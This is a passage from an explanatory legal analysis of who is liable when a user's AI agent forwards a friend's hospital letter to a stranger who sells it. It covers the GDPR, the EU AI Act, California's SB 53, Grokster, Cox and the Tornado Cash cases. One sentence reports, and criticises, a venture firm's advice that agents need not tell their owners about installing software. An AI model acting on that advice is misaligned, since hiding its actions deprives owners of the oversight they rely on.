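| Carol, who runs the community | Admitted the members and wrote the rules their agents follow | The member list, and anything her rules make agents report |
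| Dave, who runs the relay | Forwarded the encrypted message | Internet addresses, and the message's time and size |
| Mallory | Received the letter and sold it | The letter |

### The recipient and the owner

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts most of its duties on the "controller", the person or organisation that decides, alone or with others, why and how to use personal data. A controller doesn't need to be a company or to run a server. Mallory decided to sell the letter, so Mallory is a controller, and had no lawful ground for selling health information. Although this is legally the easiest part of the case, it is probably the hardest in practice, because Alice has to find out who Mallory is and an Irish court may have little power over someone on another continent.

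Bob chose the agent, gave it his email and set its task. A court would probably treat him as having decided why and how the agent used the letter, even though he never told it to send the letter to anyone. A delegation credential could show what he had allowed the agent to do. But the GDPR exempts an individual's "purely personal or household activity", which seems to cover planning a holiday with a friend.

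The EU's Court of Justice reads this exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), it held that the exemption didn't cover a Swedish church volunteer's web pages about her colleagues, because anyone on the internet could read them. In *Ryneš* (2014), it refused the exemption to a man whose home security camera also filmed the street.

Bob is probably exempt, because his agent sent one message to one recipient. That is more like a letter than a web page, and the GDPR's preamble includes correspondence among household activities. He probably wouldn't be exempt if his agent had broadcast the message to every member of a community that admits strangers, as agents in a UNaIVERSE World can. Both answers are guesses from older cases, because the court doesn't appear to have ruled on an AI agent like Bob's.

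If Bob is exempt, Alice can still sue him under ordinary Irish law, for example for breach of confidence or negligence. A negligence claim would depend on whether a careful person would have let an agent read all their email and write to strangers.

The legal position changes if Bob runs a travel agency and Alice is his customer. He then needs a lawful ground for sharing the letter, normally her explicit consent. He must also take reasonable steps to keep the letter secure and must usually report a leak to the regulator within 72 hours of learning about it, though he may never learn about it if he keeps no log.

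### The community and the relay

Carol could be a controller without seeing the letter. In 2018 the Court of Justice held that the Jehovah's Witnesses community in Finland was jointly responsible for notes its members made about people they visited, because it organised and encouraged the preaching, even if it had no access to the notes. If Carol's rules tell each agent to send a member's documents to every available adviser, she has helped decide how her community uses them. If she only keeps a list of members, the case for treating her as a controller is much weaker.

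Joint responsibility covers only the steps that a person helped to decide. Carol might therefore share responsibility for the disclosure to Mallory, but not for the later sale. If a court awarded Alice €5,000 for the disclosure and found both Bob's travel agency and Carol responsible, Alice could collect the full amount from either and leave them to divide the cost.

In April 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, issued draft guidelines on blockchains for consultation. The Board wants regulators to look at what each participant actually does, and it encourages the operators of a public blockchain's machines to form a legal entity that can act as controller. It also says that technical impossibility does not excuse breaking the GDPR. If a blockchain's designers made no provision for deleting personal data, complying might mean deleting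 the whole chain.

Carol's community could follow the same advice by forming an association that answers complaints. Deletion is less of a problem for her because peer-to-peer messages don't have to leave a permanent public record. But if her community published hashes of members' messages on a blockchain as evidence, the Board's advice would apply directly, because the Board warns that a hash of personal data can itself be personal data.

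Dave has much better protection. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a service that merely carries a message isn't liable for its contents if the service didn't start the transmission, choose the recipient or alter the message. Governments also can't impose a general duty on such a service to monitor what it carries, though a court can still order it to stop a particular violation. But any connection records Dave keeps are also personal data, and he is probably their controller.

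The model's developer is probably not a data controller for Alice's letter, because it never received the letter. If Bob had used a hosted model, Alice would have had less privacy but a known company to question, as the publishers suing OpenAI did.

### What the EU AI Act adds

The AI Act assigns duties by role. A provider develops an AI system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name, even for free. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority for anything other than personal, non-professional purposes.

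The company that trained Bob's model is the provider of a general-purpose model. It has to document the model and, if the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk, assess and reduce that risk. The agent program's developers may be providers of an AI system, but the Act exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk, fall under its bans or need a transparency notice. Bob is a deployer if he uses the program for his work as a travel agent, but not if he uses it for his own holiday. Dave is neither a provider nor a deployer, because his relay only forwards data. Carol might become a provider if she supplies members with a complete agent under the community's name.

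The duties that would most help Alice apply only to high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems to record events automatically and to let people monitor, override and stop them. Deployers must assign a competent person to supervise them. Both must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents are AI systems under the Act but not necessarily high-risk ones. The classification depends on the system's intended use, not on how sensitive its data is. An agent that a hospital uses to decide which emergency patients to treat first would be high-risk, but a travel assistant isn't, even while it is handling a hospital letter.

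Even the hospital doesn't have to comply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed these duties:

| Duty | Date it applies |
|---|---|
| Rules for general-purpose models | Already in force |
| Most transparency duties, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk duties for listed uses, such as employment, education and credit | 2 December 2027, previously 2 August 2026 |
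| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028, previously 2 August 2027 |

The law firm Steptoe points out that the amendment left most of the transparency duties on schedule. Those duties wouldn't have protected Alice, because only two agents took part in the exchange.

Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act deals badly with agents that move between personal and professional settings. Alice gave the letter to a friend for one purpose, and the harm came when it reached someone outside that relationship. A rule that classifies systems before anyone uses them can't easily prevent this. The Act also depends on providers passing information to the people who use their systems, which works less well when many people each supply one part of a system.

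### US state laws and openly released models

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must report critical safety incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. Those earning over $500 million a year have the strictest duties, including publishing a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

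SB 53 covers openly released models. Making a model available for others to use or modify counts as deploying it, so the developer has to publish a report on the model when it releases the weights. If the developer later finds a serious problem, it can warn people and correct the next version, but it can't change or switch off copies that others have already downloaded.

SB 53 leaves out almost everyone else in the example. Bob, Carol and Dave haven't trained a frontier model, and hosting one for other people doesn't make them its developer. The law also deals mainly with catastrophes, which it defines as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and one leaked hospital letter falls far below that threshold. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties under the law, so Alice couldn't use it to claim compensation.

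HIPAA, the main US law on medical privacy, wouldn't apply to Bob either. It covers hospitals, doctors, insurers and the companies that work for them, but not a friend who receives a letter from a patient. Alice would have to rely on state privacy and negligence law.

### Grokster and the limits of blaming a service

American courts faced a similar lack of a central operator when people shared music using peer-to-peer software. In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), film and music companies sued Grokster and StreamCast, which distributed free file-sharing programs. Neither firm ran a server that handled the files, so they didn't know who was copying what. A study for the film and music companies found that nearly 90% of the files available on Grokster's network were copyrighted.

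The Supreme Court ruled unanimously that a company can be liable if it distributes a product with the aim of promoting its use to infringe copyright. It found strong evidence that the firms had this aim. They had courted former users of Napster after copyright owners sued that service, and StreamCast, in a draft advertisement, asked what users would do to "get around" a shutdown. Neither firm had tried to filter out copyrighted files, and both sold advertising that gained value as people copied more. The Court sent the case back to the lower courts. In 2010 a New York court applied the same rule to the file-sharing program LimeWire, and later ordered it to shut down.

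Decentralisation was therefore no defence for a company that encouraged the harm. But the U.S. Supreme Court has since limited the liability of companies that don't encourage it, in *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (March 2026). Music companies had sent Cox, an internet provider, 163,148 notices about subscribers who were sharing music illegally, and a jury awarded them $1 billion because Cox kept serving known infringers. The Court ruled for Cox, holding that a service provider contributes to infringement only if it induces the infringement or offers a service tailored to it, and that knowing about the infringement isn't enough.

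In *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), the Congressional Research Service expects the ruling to make it harder for copyright owners to sue AI companies over what their users do. Dave looks even safer than Cox, since nobody had warned him about Mallory and he couldn't read the letter. The developers of Bob's agent program also look safe, because it has many lawful uses.

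Both cases concern copyright, however, and Alice's claim is about privacy. They are useful mainly because US courts also look for intent in other areas of law. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with the result in Cox but thought the majority's rule too narrow, and would have applied the general law on aiding and abetting. Her opinion discusses two recent cases in which the Court refused to hold suppliers liable under that law, one about terrorists' posts on social media and one about guns that reached Mexican drug cartels. In both, it wasn't enough that the companies knew some customers would do harm.

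Promoters' statements about a network could therefore matter more than its architecture. A README that promises to remove the middleman is weak evidence of bad intent, because privacy is a lawful aim. Version One Ventures' advice to agents that they needn't tell their owners about installing Pilot is harder to defend, because it encourages secrecy from the people who are supposed to supervise the agents. It doesn't, however, encourage any particular crime.

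### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash, the payment-hiding service, has led to separate legal disputes over its software and the people who built it.

The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in 2022, and six Tornado Cash users sued. Its operators could still change some of its smart contracts, but Morgan Lewis (2024) explains that the users based their case on the "immutable" ones. On 26 November 2024 the Fifth Circuit appeals court ruled that these weren't "property" and so fell outside the Treasury's sanctions power. 600 Camp's *What is “property”?* (2024) summarises the court's reasoning that because nobody can change or remove the contracts, nobody, including their creators, can own or control them. Blockworks reports that Judge Don Willett conceded the "real-world downsides" of leaving uncontrollable technology outside the sanctions, but thought it was up to Congress to change the law. The Treasury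 lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

Very little of this would help the people in Alice's case, because Bob can edit his agent or turn it off, Carol can change her rules, and Dave can unplug his relay. A sovereign agent is a closer match, but somebody owns the machine it runs on. Published model weights are perhaps the closest, because the developer can't recall the copies, though each copy is on a computer that someone controls. The ruling also interprets one word in a sanctions law, and doesn't protect people who write or run software from other charges.

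According to Mayer Brown (2025), prosecutors argued that Roman Storm, one of the founders of Tornado Cash, knew criminals were using it, continued to operate and promote it for profit, and chose not to add strong safeguards. The defence called Tornado Cash a privacy tool. In August 2025 a jury convicted Storm of unlicensed money transmission, which carries up to five years in prison, but couldn't agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion.

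Storm has asked the judge to overturn the conviction and dismiss the other charges. The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026) reports that this request was still undecided in late August 2026, with the retrial on the two remaining charges set for 26 April 2027. Storm's lawyers have cited the Cox decision to the judge. It may help their argument, but it is a civil copyright ruling and doesn't settle what counts as a criminal conspiracy.

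The one conviction so far extends only to agents and services that move money, because forwarding a hospital letter doesn't require a money transmitter's licence. The retrial could matter more, because if a jury convicts Storm mainly for running a service that criminals used and failing to add safeguards, prosecutors might try the same argument against someone like Carol. They would still have to prove that she agreed to help commit a crime, which careless rules wouldn't show.

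The case also shows that liability can fall unevenly on the people who keep a decentralised service working. Court documents showed that Chainalysis, a company that helped the government build its case, had earned fees in 2022 as a Tornado Cash "relayer", a service that helps users withdraw money without revealing their addresses. Storm called this a double standard. Chainalysis declined to comment.

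### Should the remaining chokepoints have more duties?

The best argument for putting duties on intermediaries appears in the Grokster ruling. When huge numbers of people break the law through the same product, suing each of them may be impossible, and "the only practical alternative" may be to sue the distributor. Alice has the same problem if she can't find Mallory. Sotomayor raised a related objection, that the Cox ruling would let an internet provider serve every infringer who wants a connection "without lifting a finger" to prevent the infringement.

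Others would put more responsibility on owners and developers. In *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, Krook (2026) considers agents that commit crimes nobody intended. He proposes strict liability for users when the risk is common knowledge, which would make them responsible even if they neither intended harm nor were careless. Developers would be strictly liable for public harm and systemic risks. If legislators extended strict liability to privacy, Bob would have a strong reason to limit what his agent could send. But it is hard to say when a risk becomes common knowledge, and the rule could not be enforced against an owner whom nobody can identify.

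*Decentralized Governance of AI Agents* (Chaffer, von Goins et al., 2024) proposes a global registry of agents and compulsory insurance. Insurance could compensate Alice even if Bob had no money. However, the scheme lists personal assistants as minimal-risk and would let owners certify their own, which seems wrong for an agent that can read someone's entire inbox.

One of the two main concerns of opponents of such duties is the effect on relays. If Dave were liable for the encrypted messages he carried, he would have to demand access to them, make members' software scan them before encryption, or shut down. Volunteers would probably shut down first, leaving relays to large companies that can afford lawyers. The Digital Services Act's ban on general monitoring duties reflects a similar concern.

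The other concern is that courts will punish developers for what strangers do with their code. Crypto Valley Journal quotes the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group that supports Storm, as warning that the conviction would give the government "unlimited power to prosecute any software developer" whose code others misuse. That is an exaggeration, since prosecutors argued that Storm also ran and promoted the service. But an unpaid programmer who can't afford a trial might reasonably stop publishing code long before a court clarified the difference between writing software and running a service. Members of Congress from both parties introduced a bill to protect developers in February 2026.

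Some duties don't require anyone to read messages. For example, a relay or community could be required to act on a complaint that identifies a particular key and includes evidence, such as a signed message. Cox's experience gives mixed evidence on how well this works. The company said its warnings and suspensions ended 98% of the infringement that copyright owners identified. Sony replied that Cox had cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, while disconnecting hundreds of thousands for nonpayment. Mallory could also file a false complaint to get an honest competitor removed. If the relay blocked an internet address instead of a key, everyone in the same household would lose access.

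Carol could reasonably have more duties than Dave, because she decides who joins and what their agents do by default. The law could require her to publish her rules, give members a way to complain, and make agents ask their owners before sending documents to a newcomer. That last requirement might have prevented the leak without letting her read anything. The law could require Dave to obey court orders and respond to well-supported complaints. The software's authors should answer for promoting harmful uses, but not for every copy of their code.

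These duties would still not cover a community with no one in Carol's role, where members generate their own keys and share a set of rules that nobody maintains. Alice could then pursue only Bob and Mallory, and she would need Bob's agent to have kept a record of where it sent her letter.
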